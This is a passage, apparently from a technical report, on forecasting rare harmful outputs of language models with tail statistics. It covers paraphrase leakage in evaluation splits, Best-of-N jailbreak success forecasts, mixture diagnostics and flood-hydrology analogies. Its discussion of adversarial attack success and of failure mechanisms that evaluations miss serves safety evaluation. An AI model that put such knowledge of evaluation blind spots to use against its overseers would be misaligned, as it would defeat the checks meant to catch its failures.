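Their appendices report forecasts of five scores on WildChat conversations, with deployment sets ten times the size of the evaluation sets. The table gives the average forecast error, measured in local slopes, the unit used earlier for the rank term. An exponential tail would give about +0.79 in every column.

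| Score | 1,000 evaluation inputs | 5,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive first word, Qwen3-0.6B | −2.53 | +0.35 | +3.38 |
| Length of the reply | +0.58 | +1.85 | +0.99 |
| Toxicity, from the Detoxify classifier | +1.09 | +2.46 | +0.95 |
| Improbability of the reply, average per token | +1.71 | +0.83 | +0.60 |
| Improbability of the reply, total | +1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

The first row uses nearly the same score as the test on eleven models. Its forecasts are too low when made from small evaluation sets and too high when made from large ones, so the tail seems to be heavier than exponential at moderately rare levels and lighter at rarer ones. A mixture could have this shape, but so could a single distribution. In a mixture, prompts that make an offensive word likely would first lift the tail above the line, and the tail would then flatten once nearly all of the top scores came from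 those prompts.

Part of the flattening comes from the design of the test. For this score, the researchers drew the largest deployment sets, of 250,000 prompts, with replacement from a pool of 121,097, so no set could contain a score above the pool's maximum. If the tail were exponential, this limit would raise the average error by a little under one local slope, so it explains only some of the +3.38.

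Schwarzer and Niekum estimated the curvature by fitting a parabola near the top of the evaluation scores, but the result depended on how many scores they included. For reply length, the estimated contribution of curvature was −4.7 local slopes with a narrow window and +2.5 with a wide one, while the total error stayed at about +1.85. They attribute the large over-predictions to scores approaching an upper limit but do not rule out a combination of mechanisms, so the cause of the WildChat errors is still uncertain.

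### Paraphrases on both sides of the split

The reliable forecast in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* covered queries that were probably less new than they seem. The 7,725 queries consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The paper describes the 30/70 split between evaluation and deployment as random and mentions no grouping by original request, so paraphrases of the same request probably appeared in both sets.

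If the researchers split individual paraphrases at random, the evaluation set contained an average of 7.5 paraphrases of each request. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request went to the deployment set is about 0.7^25, or 1 in 7,500, so all 309 requests most likely appeared in both sets. If the researchers had held out whole requests instead, each request would have had a 70% chance of being absent from the evaluation set.

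Rewording can greatly change a query's risk, which made the test nontrivial. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 15 in 10,000 for the worst of the 25 paraphrases. An evaluation set could easily contain several harmless versions of a request and miss the most dangerous one. The good result is evidence that evaluators can forecast the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but it doesn't show that they can do the same for new requests.

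### Repeated attempts and a single Beta distribution

An attacker can also send the same query many times and needs only one harmful response. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how often such attacks succeed as the number of attempts grows. They assume that the probability of success, p, varies between queries according to a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

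p^(c−1)·(1 − p)^(d−1).

The share of queries with no harmful response after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N across queries, where p is a query's chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt. If p follows a Beta distribution, this share is approximately a constant times N^(−c) for large N. The number of attempts needed to get a harmful response therefore has a power-law tail with xi = 1/c, where c depends on how many queries have p close to zero.

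Feng and colleagues used 100 samples to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. In their tests, a single Beta distribution was evidently accurate enough to extrapolate tenfold.

The assumption could still fail if some queries resist attack for a separate reason. If 60% of queries have produced a harmful response after 100 attempts and c is 0.3, the power law predicts that the remaining 40% will halve by 1,000 attempts, giving a success rate of about 80%. But if a filter always blocks three quarters of those remaining queries, the success rate can never exceed 70%. A Beta distribution with c above zero includes no group of queries that always resist, so its forecast success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase.

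This forecast also differs from a forecast of the worst query in a deployment. An evaluator won't find a new kind of query by making more attempts at familiar ones. An evaluator who used the fitted Beta distribution to forecast the worst query would rely on a curve fitted to all the queries, as in the log-normal method that did poorly for Jones and colleagues.

### Mixtures that the tests have not covered

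Most of these tests split one pool of inputs at random, so they cannot include a failure mechanism that is missing from the whole pool. Suppose one query in a million triggers a failure mechanism. A pool of 100,000 queries, like those of Jones and colleagues, has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of a billion queries would contain about 1,000. The closest test to this case is the version of the password game that uses different prompt families in evaluation and deployment. Its forecasts were off by about 3.7 orders of magnitude.

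Nor has anyone tested these forecasts on an evaluation set that contains many inputs from a known heavy-tailed mechanism but gets few of its top scores from them. In the earlier example of two power laws, the Hill forecast was still 28 times too low with 100 such inputs. The password game doesn't test this case, because its evaluation sets seldom contain even one tuned prompt. A version with dozens of inputs from the heavier mechanism would show whether the top few scores give enough warning.

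Another untested case is a mixture of light-tailed distributions that looks heavy-tailed, which mainly affects POT and the Hill estimator. The published forecasts use the Gumbel-tail method, fit a curve to all the scores, or use the evaluation scores directly. Schwarzer and Niekum did try a generalized Pareto fit, but they report only how much its error fell after they fine-tuned the models to make forecasts more accurate.

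Held-out tests are also poor at detecting grader errors, because the same grader usually scores both the evaluation and deployment sets. If it wrongly flags a certain kind of harmless response, it will do so in both sets. The forecast can then closely match the deployment scores even though both reflect the grader's mistakes. Detecting these errors would require human labels for the top-scoring responses from each set.

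The safety tests forecast how likely a model was to give a bad response, produce a particular word or pick one option over another, mostly in a single exchange. They did not measure how much harm a failure would cause, or cover long agent tasks in which several different things could go wrong.

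## Checking whether a tail mixes several mechanisms

Before release, an evaluator has only the m evaluation scores and cannot compare a forecast with deployment, but the exceedances may still show signs of a mixture. An analyst normally starts with plots, which take a few minutes, then runs formal tests, and finally reads and labels the highest-scoring responses. The two-Pareto mixture is a hard case. With 10,000 inputs, 1% of them from the heavier-tailed mechanism, the plots and tests almost always miss the mixture, but labels usually reveal it.

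### Four plots

| Plot | One mechanism with a generalized Pareto tail | Mixture | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log survival against score (exponential tails) or log score (power laws) | Straight line | Line bends and becomes flatter | A single tail heavier than the plot assumes, or power-law scores with a constant added |
| Mean excess against threshold | Straight line with slope xi/(1 − xi) | Line bends, or rises and then falls | One stray high score, or a ceiling on the score |
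| Hill estimate against k | Roughly level for a pure power law | Estimate rises as k falls | Power-law scores with a constant added |
| POT estimate of xi against threshold | Roughly level | Estimate drifts up or down | Any tail that approaches its limit slowly, such as the lognormal |

A bend in the log survival plot is the most direct sign of a mixture, because each mechanism has its own slope. In the two-Pareto example, the slope on log-log axes is −4 for the common mechanism and −2 for the rarer one. The average slope is about −3.9 between the 1,000th and 100th highest of the 10,000 scores, and −3.7 between the 100th and 10th. Sampling noise in the second average is about 0.5, which is larger than the difference between the two, so the bend is not visible.

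The mean excess is the average amount by which scores above a threshold exceed it. Plotting it against the threshold is a good way to reveal a separate cluster of high scores. In the earlier mixture, one input in 10,000 comes from a mechanism whose scores start at 15, and all other scores are exponential with mean 1. The mean excess is about 1 at low thresholds, climbs to 4.5 at a threshold of 10.5, and falls back to 1 at 15. To see this shape clearly, an analyst needs perhaps ten inputs from the rare mechanism, or about 100,000 inputs in all. With only one such input, the plot also rises and falls, but any outlier would produce the same pattern.

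The mean excess plot is less useful in the two-Pareto example. The heavier component has infinite variance, so the right-hand end of the plot can depend mostly on the single highest score.

### Why the Hill plot looks stable

As k falls from 1,000 to 10, the average Hill estimate in this example rises from 0.26 to 0.32, and its standard error grows from 0.008 to 0.10. A typical plot therefore looks level at large k and noisy at small k. The usual advice is to read xi off the level part, which gives about 0.26 when the true value is 0.5.

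The plot is level because the rarer mechanism's share of the exceedances grows slowly, from 3% to 27% over this range. From a stable estimate, the analyst can conclude that the same mechanism supplies most of the exceedances at each of these thresholds, but not which mechanism supplies the scores above the highest one observed. The analyst would need about 200,000 inputs, twenty times as many as the example has, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the estimate between the top 10% and the top 1% of scores.

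A plot of the POT estimate has the same problem. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate's standard error grows from 0.04 for the top 10% of scores to 0.46 for the top 0.1%, enough to hide the underlying rise in xi from 0.29 to 0.44. Belzile and Davison add that these plots are hard to interpret because estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, and that a level plot does not guarantee that the model fits.

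Plots can also drift with only one mechanism. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) drew 5,000 observations from each of two distributions with the same tail index. The Hill plot was accurate for the pure Pareto distribution but never settled for the other. Statisticians call such plots "Hill horror plots", and *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) notes that power laws shifted by a constant can produce them too. A drifting plot is therefore weak evidence of a second mechanism, though it is a good reason to look for one.

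A pile of scores at or near zero, which is common when most responses are harmless, can also cause problems. In *Robust Modeling of Extremes in the Presence of Inliers*, Nila, Das and Balakrishna (2026) simulated data with such a pile and a known tail above a known threshold. The mean excess, stability and Hill plots could all give misleading values for the threshold and for xi. A fit above the true threshold excludes the low scores, but they can still mislead an analyst using the plots to find that threshold. They also affect rules based on percentiles. If half of the scores are zero, the top 5% of all scores is the top 10% of the nonzero scores.

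### Two good fits that disagreed

Rainfall at Maiquetia airport in Venezuela is a real case in which the plots did contain a warning. In December 1999, 120, 410 and 290 millimetres of rain fell on three consecutive days, and the resulting destruction killed around 30,000 people. The largest daily total was almost three times the maximum of the preceding 40 years. Before the disaster, a Gumbel distribution had fitted the annual maxima with no apparent problems.

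Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, fitted generalized Pareto curves to the earlier rainfall for December to April. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, xi was 0.27 and the estimated return period for 410 millimetres was about 600 years. At the 99th percentile, xi was −0.03 and the return period was about 30 million years. Neither fit looked poor on the usual diagnostic plots. The standard error of xi was 0.14 in both fits, so the estimates differed by about two standard errors.

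The higher threshold gave the worse answer, although theory recommends high thresholds. Süveges and Davison suggest that the rain may have come from a mixture of atmospheric processes. A frequent light-tailed process would dominate around the 99th percentile, while a rarer heavy-tailed process would mostly produce lower totals but occasionally an enormous one. Raising the threshold would then remove much of the evidence about the heavy tail. An analyst who sees estimates this far apart should report both, since goodness of fit doesn't show which to trust.

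Their paper also proposes a formal test of whether the model is suitable, which needs about 80 exceedances for its usual critical values to be accurate. The test uses the time gaps between exceedances and ignores how large the exceedances are. If the evaluation inputs are independent and in random order, those gaps have the same pattern whether or not the scores are a mixture, so the test cannot detect a mixture. It might be useful for deployment logs, where attacks can arrive in bursts.

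### Automatic threshold selection

Many procedures choose the threshold automatically, and an analyst might use one in the hope of finding a threshold above the crossover. Belzile and Davison compared 39 procedures, 18 that fit a generalized Pareto curve and 21 that mostly use the Hill estimator. In their main simulations, they drew samples of 2,000 from 16 distributions and estimated the value that one observation in 1,000 exceeds.

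No procedure was best for every distribution. Among those that fit a generalized Pareto curve, two did reasonably well:

- **TAILS** compares the observed quantiles with those of curves fitted to resampled data, and gives more weight to the highest quantiles.
- **Bayesian model averaging** combines the forecasts from many thresholds. It weights each threshold by how well the fit predicts high observations that were left out.

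Many of the other procedures usually chose the lowest available threshold, the 80th percentile. Belzile and Davison also used the true answer to calculate which threshold would have given the most accurate estimate in each case. That threshold was usually between the 87th and 90th percentiles, so noise mattered about as much as the choice of threshold.

None of the 16 distributions is a mixture of overlapping components. The closest are two piecewise generalized Pareto distributions, in which xi changes at a fixed level. In one of them, xi is −0.5 up to the 90th percentile and 0.25 above it. For that distribution, the procedures that fit a generalized Pareto curve had median errors between 3.5 times (TAILS) and 4.7 times those of the best possible threshold, compared with 1.6 to 2.0 times for an exponential distribution. About 200 of the 2,000 observations lay above the change in xi, whereas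 only about two of the 10,000 scores in the two-Pareto example lie above the crossover. The simulations are therefore a reasonable guide to choosing a threshold when there is one mechanism, but they help little with a mixture whose crossover is near the edge of the data.

An analyst can also fit the curve at a low threshold and check whether it predicts the highest observed scores. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) formalizes this check as a series of bets that should break even on average if the model is right. But the two-Pareto example would probably pass, because a Hill fit to the top 1,000 scores predicts that one in 1,000 inputs will score above 5.9, close to the true value of 6.1. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of newer methods, calls extrapolation performance extremely difficult to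 evaluate in practice and recommends relying mainly on theoretical analysis.

### Goodness-of-fit tests

The Anderson–Darling test measures the distance between the exceedances and a fitted curve. The analyst sorts the k exceedances from lowest to highest, calculates the probability z that the fitted curve assigns to values below each one, and computes

A² = −k − (1/k)·Σ (2i − 1)·[log z(i) + log(1 − z(k+1−i))],

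where the sum runs over i from 1 to k. The logarithms give extra weight to mismatches at both ends of the curve. Because the analyst estimated xi and sigma from the same scores, critical values for a fully known curve would be too lenient, so software often simulates samples from the fitted curve to find the right ones.

Those simulated samples need the same rounding as the data. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, rounding the data greatly changed the thresholds chosen by one procedure based on this test, because its software compared rounded data with unrounded simulations. Elicitation probabilities estimated from few responses have the same problem.

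The test can detect a mixture whose components are very different. When Zhou scored completions by how improbable their words were, the test rejected the generalized Pareto curve for every model, with more than 1,400 exceedances in each fit at the 95th percentile. Zhou attributes this to the tail mixing very different kinds of text. But a rejection only shows that the curve fits badly. The test also rejected the curve for most of the raw toxicity scores, because those scores have a ceiling.

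A gradual change from one power law to another is much harder to detect, because a generalized Pareto curve can fit it closely. With 10,000 inputs, a test designed for exactly the two-Pareto mixture, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would detect the mixture about 9% of the time from the top 1,000 scores and 6% of the time from the top 100. To detect it 80% of the time, the test would need about 21,000 scores above the one-in-10 threshold (210,000 inputs) or 8,000 above the one-in-100 threshold (800,000 inputs). The Anderson–Darling test would need even more because it checks for any kind of mismatch.

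### One component against two

An analyst who suspects a mixture can fit two generalized Pareto components and check whether they fit the exceedances better than one. The second component adds three parameters (its own xi and sigma, and a weight). The usual test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, which in ordinary problems follows a chi-squared distribution when the extra parameters are unnecessary.

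That result fails for mixtures. If there is really only one component, the second component's weight is zero, the edge of its allowed range, and the second component's xi and sigma can take any value without changing the fit. *Testing the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Normal Regression Model* (2022) lists both problems and also notes that the matrix used to calculate standard errors becomes singular. According to *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), the statistic can grow without limit in large samples unless the model meets several extra conditions.

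The problem is worse with generalized Pareto components, because the likelihood can become infinite at any observed score, not just the highest, when xi is below −1. The analyst therefore has to restrict xi, for example to values above −0.5.

In practice, analysts usually simulate the distribution of the statistic, a method called the parametric bootstrap. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) uses it to compare each number of components with the next. For exceedances, the steps would be:

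1. Fit one component and two components to the k exceedances, and record the gain in log-likelihood.
2. Simulate perhaps 1,000 samples of k exceedances from the one-component fit.
3. Fit both models to each simulated sample and record the gain.
4. Take the share of simulated gains that are at least as large as the real one as the p-value.

This corrects the false-alarm rate but can't add information that the exceedances lack. A significant result may also mean only that the tail is not generalized Pareto, since two components can approximate many single distributions. A good fit with two components doesn't prove that there are two, either. Panov and Morozova fitted a two-component model to the 2019 returns of BMW shares, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject it, with p-values of about 0.77. A single distribution could fit those returns just as well.

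### Zhou's protocol

Zhou designed the protocol to test whether xi can distinguish two language models that look alike on simpler measures, but three of its five requirements, which Zhou calls gates, apply to any tail forecast.

| Gate | Requirement, with Zhou's default values |
|---|---|
| 1. Similar means | The 95% interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.10 on the logit scale |
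| 2. Similar bad cases | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth lies within ±0.20 |
| 3. Sample size | At least 500 exceedances for each model |
| 4. Goodness of fit | The Anderson–Darling p-value is above 0.05 for both models |
| 5. Stability | Moving the threshold by two percentiles either way changes xi by less than 0.05 |

A pair that passes all five gates must also have xi estimates that differ by more than 0.10 and 95% intervals that don't overlap. Zhou fixed the gates and tolerances before the main runs.

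The sample-size gate rejected a pilot result that looked convincing. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy whose inputs had been disturbed by random noise, using 2,000 prompts for each. The estimates of xi were 0.69 and 0.97, but the pilot had only 100 exceedances per version, so the difference of 0.28 was little more than one standard error. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot had passed the Anderson–Darling test easily, but goodness-of-fit tests have less power to find a mismatch in a small sample.

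The stability gate rejected a second false positive. Zhou compared four models, now on the logit scale, at the 95th, 96th, 97th, 98th and 99th percentiles. At the 97th, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates, their intervals did not overlap, and their estimates differed by 0.139. No pair passed at any of the other four thresholds. Qwen's estimates rose and fell from one threshold to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and its estimate at the 97th percentile was one of the highest. An analyst who looked only at that threshold would have reported a difference between the models.

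To choose the sample size, Zhou starts from the standard error of the difference between two POT estimates, (1 + xi)·√(2/k). An ordinary test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a difference of D if

k ≥ 15.7·(1 + xi)²/D².

When xi is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.10 therefore requires about 1,570 exceedances per model, or about 31,400 prompts with the threshold at the 95th percentile. A difference of 0.20 requires 393 exceedances, and a difference of 0.05 requires 6,280. If xi is 0.5, all of these counts are 2.25 times as large.

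Zhou describes the formula as a minimum because the protocol's own criteria are stricter than the ordinary test. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, pairs with a true difference of 0.15 met the protocol's final criteria about 90% of the time, but pairs with a true difference of 0.10 met them less than half the time. When there was no difference, at most 4% of pairs met them.

On real data, the protocol has rejected claims but has not yet confirmed one. Only one pair of models was similar enough to pass the first two gates at the 99th percentile, and its difference in xi was 0.095, just below the required 0.10. It is therefore unclear whether the protocol would detect a real difference between language models.

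Passing the gates is also no evidence that a tail has a single mechanism. With 30,000 inputs, the two-Pareto example would have 1,500 exceedances of the 95th percentile and would usually pass the Anderson–Darling test. Its fitted xi would rise by only about 0.04 on average between the 95th and 99th percentiles.

### Labelling the highest scores

The human audit described earlier removes grader errors from the top k. The scores don't show what caused the remaining real failures, so the readers can also record each one's apparent cause during the audit, such as the kind of attack or task. They should agree on the categories beforehand and include one for unclear cases. They should also label the failures without seeing the scores, so that they don't assign the most extreme ones to a separate mechanism.

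The analyst can then plot each mechanism's share of the exceedances against the threshold. In the two-Pareto example, the rarer mechanism supplies about 31 of the top 1,000 scores, 10 of the top 100 and 3 of the top 10. If both mechanisms had the same tail, it would supply only about 3 of the top 100. In most evaluation sets, comparing the top 100 with the other 900 would reveal the difference.

The shares also give a rough estimate of the crossover. For two power laws, the ratio of the rarer mechanism's exceedances to the common one's is

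(w2/w1)·u^(1/xi1 − 1/xi2),

so the log of this ratio is a straight line when the analyst plots it against log u. The crossover is where the line reaches zero. In the example, the ratio is 0.032 at a threshold of 1.79 and 0.106 at 3.23, and a line through those two points reaches zero at the correct score of 9.95. With real samples the estimate would be much less exact, because it depends on a few dozen responses.

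To compare the two tails formally, the analyst computes a Hill estimate from each mechanism's exceedances and divides the difference by its standard error, √(H1²/k1 + H2²/k2). *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) describes a test of this kind and another for data that are not independent. It recommends first shifting the scores by a constant so that they roughly follow a Pareto distribution, because otherwise the Hill estimates are biased.

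With the top 1,000 scores labelled, the estimates in the example would be about 0.25 ± 0.01 for the common mechanism and 0.50 ± 0.09 for the rarer one (± one standard error). The test would detect the difference about 80% of the time. Without labels, even the ideal test needed 210,000 inputs to do as well, compared with 10,000 here. If only the top 100 were labelled, about ten of those responses would come from the rarer mechanism, and the test would detect the difference about a third of the time.

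At 50 responses an afternoon, sorting 1,000 by mechanism by hand takes 20 afternoons. An evaluator could use a language model for a first sort and have people check the smaller groups, where mistakes matter most. If the sorting wrongly put 3% of the common mechanism's responses in the rarer mechanism's group, nearly half of that group would be mislabelled, and its Hill estimate would fall from 0.50 to about 0.38.

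The analyst can also remove one mechanism at a time and refit the curve to the remaining scores. This works well when a few responses control the fit. In the earlier case where a single input from a rare mechanism scored 16, removing that input would lower the Gumbel-tail forecast from about 40 to 11.5. A large change like this shows that the forecast depends on one mechanism, although the lower forecast isn't necessarily better.

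The Hill estimate can change little when the analyst removes the responses from a mechanism that dominates the far tail. In the two-Pareto example, removing the ten responses from the rarer mechanism from the top 100 responses lowers the estimate from 0.27 to 0.25, which is less than one standard error. Yet that mechanism produces about 99% of all scores above 100.

### Mechanisms missing from the evaluation set

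If a mechanism produced none of the m evaluation inputs, no plot, test or label can reveal it, and the analyst can only put a limit on how common it is. A mechanism with a weight of about 3/m has a 5% chance of being missed, so 3/m is the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. A deployment of n inputs could then contain up to about 3n/m inputs from the missing mechanism.

With m = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, the limit on the weight is 0.3%, so the deployment could contain about 3,000 inputs from a mechanism that the evaluator has never seen. The limit restricts only how common the mechanism is, not how high its scores are. If those scores were all higher than the scores in the evaluation set, the forecast would be too low for every level rarer than about one in 333.

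The evaluator can claim this limit only after checking all m inputs for the mechanism. If readers label only the 50 highest-scoring of 1,000 inputs and do not find the mechanism, it could still supply up to about 6% of the exceedances and any share of the lower scores. In an earlier example, a heavy-tailed component made up half of the inputs but almost never appeared among the top scores of an evaluation set.

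Several mechanisms missing from the evaluation set can also have a combined weight above 3/m. The standard Good–Turing estimate of their total weight is the number of mechanisms that appear exactly once in the set, divided by m. If readers sorted all 1,000 inputs by mechanism and found 20 mechanisms that appeared once each, they would estimate that about 2% of deployment inputs, or 20,000 in a million, come from missing mechanisms.

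Both calculations assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the evaluation set, so they do not cover an attack that someone invents after the evaluation. Even under that assumption, a larger evaluation set lowers the limit slowly. With 10,000 inputs, a missing mechanism could account for about 300 of the million deployment inputs. To bring that number below one, the evaluator would have to test about three million inputs, three times as many as in the deployment, and find no examples of the mechanism.

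## What flood hydrologists do with records of mixed origin

Hydrologists also have to forecast events rarer than any in their data, and they have known for decades that the data mix several causes. They usually work with annual peaks, the highest flow at a river gauge in each year. One record may contain floods from spring snowmelt, thunderstorms, tropical cyclones, ice jams and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain. Hydrologists say such a record comes from a mixed population. PreventionWeb's *Results show a need to revise existing methods for estimating flood risk* summarizes a study by Guo Yu and colleagues of 308 watersheds in the western United States. Two or three types of flood were frequent in 64% of the watersheds, and floods involving rain tended to be substantially larger than snowmelt floods.

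Engineers who design levees or map floodplains often need to estimate the 100-year flood, the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. Many gauge records are shorter than 100 years, so engineers have to extrapolate. Going from 50 years of data to a 100-year flood is a much smaller step than going from 1,000 test inputs to 100,000. But if hurricanes reach a river only once in a decade or two, even a long record contains few of them.

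### The federal guidelines

US federal agencies follow *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), known as Bulletin 17C. The standard method fits one curve to all the annual peaks, the log-Pearson Type III distribution. It has three parameters, which are the mean, standard deviation and skew of the logarithms of the peaks. If the skew is positive, the upper tail is close to a power law with

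xi = ½ × skew × standard deviation of the natural logarithms.

A few huge floods from a second cause increase the skew, and therefore xi. England and colleagues list abnormally large skews and abrupt changes in the slope of the frequency curve as signs of a mixed population.

If a site has at least two distinct and "generally independent" causes of floods, they advise that "it may be more reliable to segregate the flood data by cause". The hydrologist then fits a curve to each type and combines the curves. This advice comes with three conditions:

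- The hydrologist should not simply divide floods by calendar period, unless the floods in each period clearly have different weather conditions behind them.
- Regional skews, which hydrologists borrow from neighbouring gauges to steady the estimate from a short record, are valid only if they describe the same type of flood.
- If no "objective and hydrologically meaningful criterion" separates the types, the hydrologist must treat the record as a single population.

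The 1982 edition, Bulletin 17B, gave nearly the same advice. Neither edition contains a tested procedure. England and colleagues state that their work group did not evaluate the methods for separating and combining floods. *Addressing Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analyses* (Breverman, Bartles and colleagues, 2023) points out that both editions leave the identification and treatment of mixed populations to future study.

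The Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group gives more practical advice in its *Bulletin 17-B Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency Frequently Asked Questions* (2005). One log-Pearson curve often approximates a mixture well, so the Work Group sees no benefit in separating the floods by cause if the curve fits and the record includes an adequate sample of every important source of flooding.

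The first test is more reliable for a 100-year flood than for the very rare failures discussed earlier, because such a flood is usually not far beyond the data. The second requires knowledge from outside the record, because a gauge's 30-year record without a hurricane can fit the curve perfectly and still omit the cause of the worst floods.

### Separating the floods and combining the curves

Morris (1982), in *Mixed-Population Frequency Analysis*, a training document for the US Army Corps of Engineers, explained how to combine curves for hurricane and non-hurricane floods. The general procedure has four steps:

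1. Classify each flood by its physical cause.
2. Find the largest flood of each type in every year, or all the floods of each type above a threshold.
3. Fit a separate curve to each type.
4. Combine the curves.

The size of a flood should not affect its classification. If a hydrologist labelled all the largest floods as hurricane floods, the curve for ordinary floods would be missing the largest ones, and the curve for hurricane floods would be missing the smaller ones. Breverman and colleagues instead used weather records to classify floods on the Lehigh River in Pennsylvania. They attributed a flood to a tropical cyclone if the storm or its remnants had passed within 250 kilometres of the gauge within a set number of days before the flood. That number was five plus the natural logarithm of the drainage area in square miles, rounded up, which gives 13 days for the largest watershed. They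 classified the remaining floods as rain-on-snow if the snowpack had lost more than 10 millimetres of water beforehand, and as rainfall otherwise.

The second step often requires more data, because a record of annual peaks includes only one flood per year. If rain caused the peak, that year's largest snowmelt flood is missing. Christensen and Hayes (2023), in *Flow Frequency Mixed-Population Analysis*, used 15-minute readings, daily flows and, for one river, data from a downstream gauge to fill such gaps for two Army Corps studies.

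The rule for the fourth step depends on what the curves describe. Let F1(x) be the probability that the year's largest flood of type 1 is no higher than x, and F2(x) the same for type 2. The year's largest flood of either type is no higher than x only if both of these are, so for independent types the distribution functions multiply:

F(x) = F1(x)·F2(x).

If P1 and P2 are the annual probabilities of exceeding x, the combined probability is therefore 1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2). If the curves instead give the average number of floods per year above x, the rates add:

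rate(x) = rate1(x) + rate2(x).

The two rules agree when floods occur independently and at a steady average rate. The probability of a year with no flood above x is then exp(−rate), and multiplying two such probabilities adds the rates.

Suppose ordinary storms cause ten rises in a river's flow each year, and the rises that exceed a given level become ten times rarer each time that level goes up by 10,000 cubic feet per second. Tropical cyclones cause only one rise every ten years, but it takes an increase of 40,000 cubic feet per second to make their rises ten times rarer.

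| Flow, cubic feet per second | Ordinary floods above it, per year | Cyclone floods above it, per year | Total | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.132 | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 36 years |
| 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 91 years |
| 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.0057 | 175 years |

Based on ordinary floods alone, the 100-year flood would be about 30,000, but the river exceeds that flow every 36 years on average. The true 100-year flood is about 41,000. The crossover level is about 27,000, which the river exceeds roughly once in 23 years. A 30-year record would contain about three cyclone floods of any size, and there is a 39% chance that none exceeds 20,000.

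The product rule gives the same answer. In any year, the probability of exceeding 30,000 is 1.0% for ordinary floods and 1.8% for cyclone floods, so the combined probability is 1 − 0.9900 × 0.9824, or about 2.7%.

The Work Group gives a different formula for a hydrologist who has only one labelled flood for each year:

F(x) = p·Fh(x) + (1 − p)·Fo(x).

In this formula, p is the share of years in which a hurricane caused the annual flood, Fh describes the annual floods in those years, and Fo describes those in all other years. For example, if p is 10%, and 20% of the hurricane floods and 1% of the others exceed x, the annual probability is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 2.9%. Using the 20% and 1% in the product rule would give 20.8%, about seven times too high, because the 20% applies only to years with a hurricane flood.

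### How much separation changes the estimates

In many places, separating floods by type changes little. Barth, Villarini and White (2019), in *Accounting for Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analysis*, separated atmospheric-river floods from all others at 43 gauges in the western United States and compared the single and combined curves. The two curves were similar at 34 gauges and notably different in the upper tail at the other nine. One reason was that the two types of flood had markedly different skews.

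The other reason was very small annual peaks, which can distort the upper end of a fitted curve. Orestimba Creek in California, for example, had no flow in 12 of 82 years. Bulletin 17C includes a test to identify such peaks and limit their influence, so that the fit depends mainly on the larger floods.

Each of the 43 gauges had at least 50 years of data, including at least 25 annual peaks caused by atmospheric rivers. The study is therefore good evidence about mixtures with a well-sampled mechanism, but it provides little evidence about mechanisms with only two or three floods in the record.

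For the US Geological Survey, Murphy's *Evaluation of mixed-population flood-frequency analysis* (2001) separated ordinary floods, tropical-cyclone floods and floods from the release of ice jams. A single distribution fitted the data poorly, and a few unusually high floods caused the large skews. At Massachusetts gauges with little data, the single distribution underestimated the tropical-cyclone component.

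Ice jams were a known danger in Glendive, Montana, on the Yellowstone River, and one in March 2014 led to evacuations. Christensen and Hayes therefore combined separate curves for ice-affected and open-water floods, but the result was nearly identical to the single curve. Almost all the annual peak flows had occurred in May, June or July, after the ice had gone. Ice jams raise the water level by blocking the channel, so the water can be dangerously high even when the flow is modest. Separating the floods by cause could not correct for this, because the curves were based on flow. The Army Corps then analysed water levels as well.

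Separating floods by cause had the opposite result on the Elkhorn River in Nebraska. In March 2019, rain fell on a record snowpack over deeply frozen ground, and the flood was so large that no single curve gave a realistic fit at the West Point gauge. Christensen and Hayes separated snowmelt floods from rainfall floods, and the curve combining the two fitted better.

They sorted the floods by season, counting those from January to March as snowmelt and the rest as rainfall, because classifying each event at 14 gauges would have taken too many resources. As a check, they examined 14 floods from February and March at West Point and found that 12 involved snowmelt. The improved fit doesn't show that the method would have forecast the 2019 flood, because the need for separate curves only became apparent when that flood occurred.

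The largest changes were on the Lehigh River. For floods with return periods of 50 to 100 years, the combined estimates of Breverman and colleagues differed from the single-curve estimates by 9% to 85% across five gauges, and most were higher. But separation was not the only difference between the methods, because only the single curve used historical evidence about floods before the gauges existed. At Bethlehem, where annual peaks date from 1902, the flood of August 1955 would be roughly a one-in-120-year event based on the gauge record alone. Historical evidence indicates that it was the largest since at least 1786, so it may be closer to one in 240. Breverman and colleagues agree that the cyclone floods are probably rarer than their curve implies, so part of the increase may be an overestimate.

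### The two-component extreme value distribution

Hydrologists can also fit a mixture without knowing the cause of any flood. Rossi, Fiorentino and Versace (1984), in *Two-Component Extreme Value Distribution for Flood Frequency Analysis*, developed such a method for 39 records of annual floods in Italy. When they assumed that all floods came from one exponential component, a significant number of the observed floods appeared to be outliers. They therefore assumed two components, each with exponential flood sizes:

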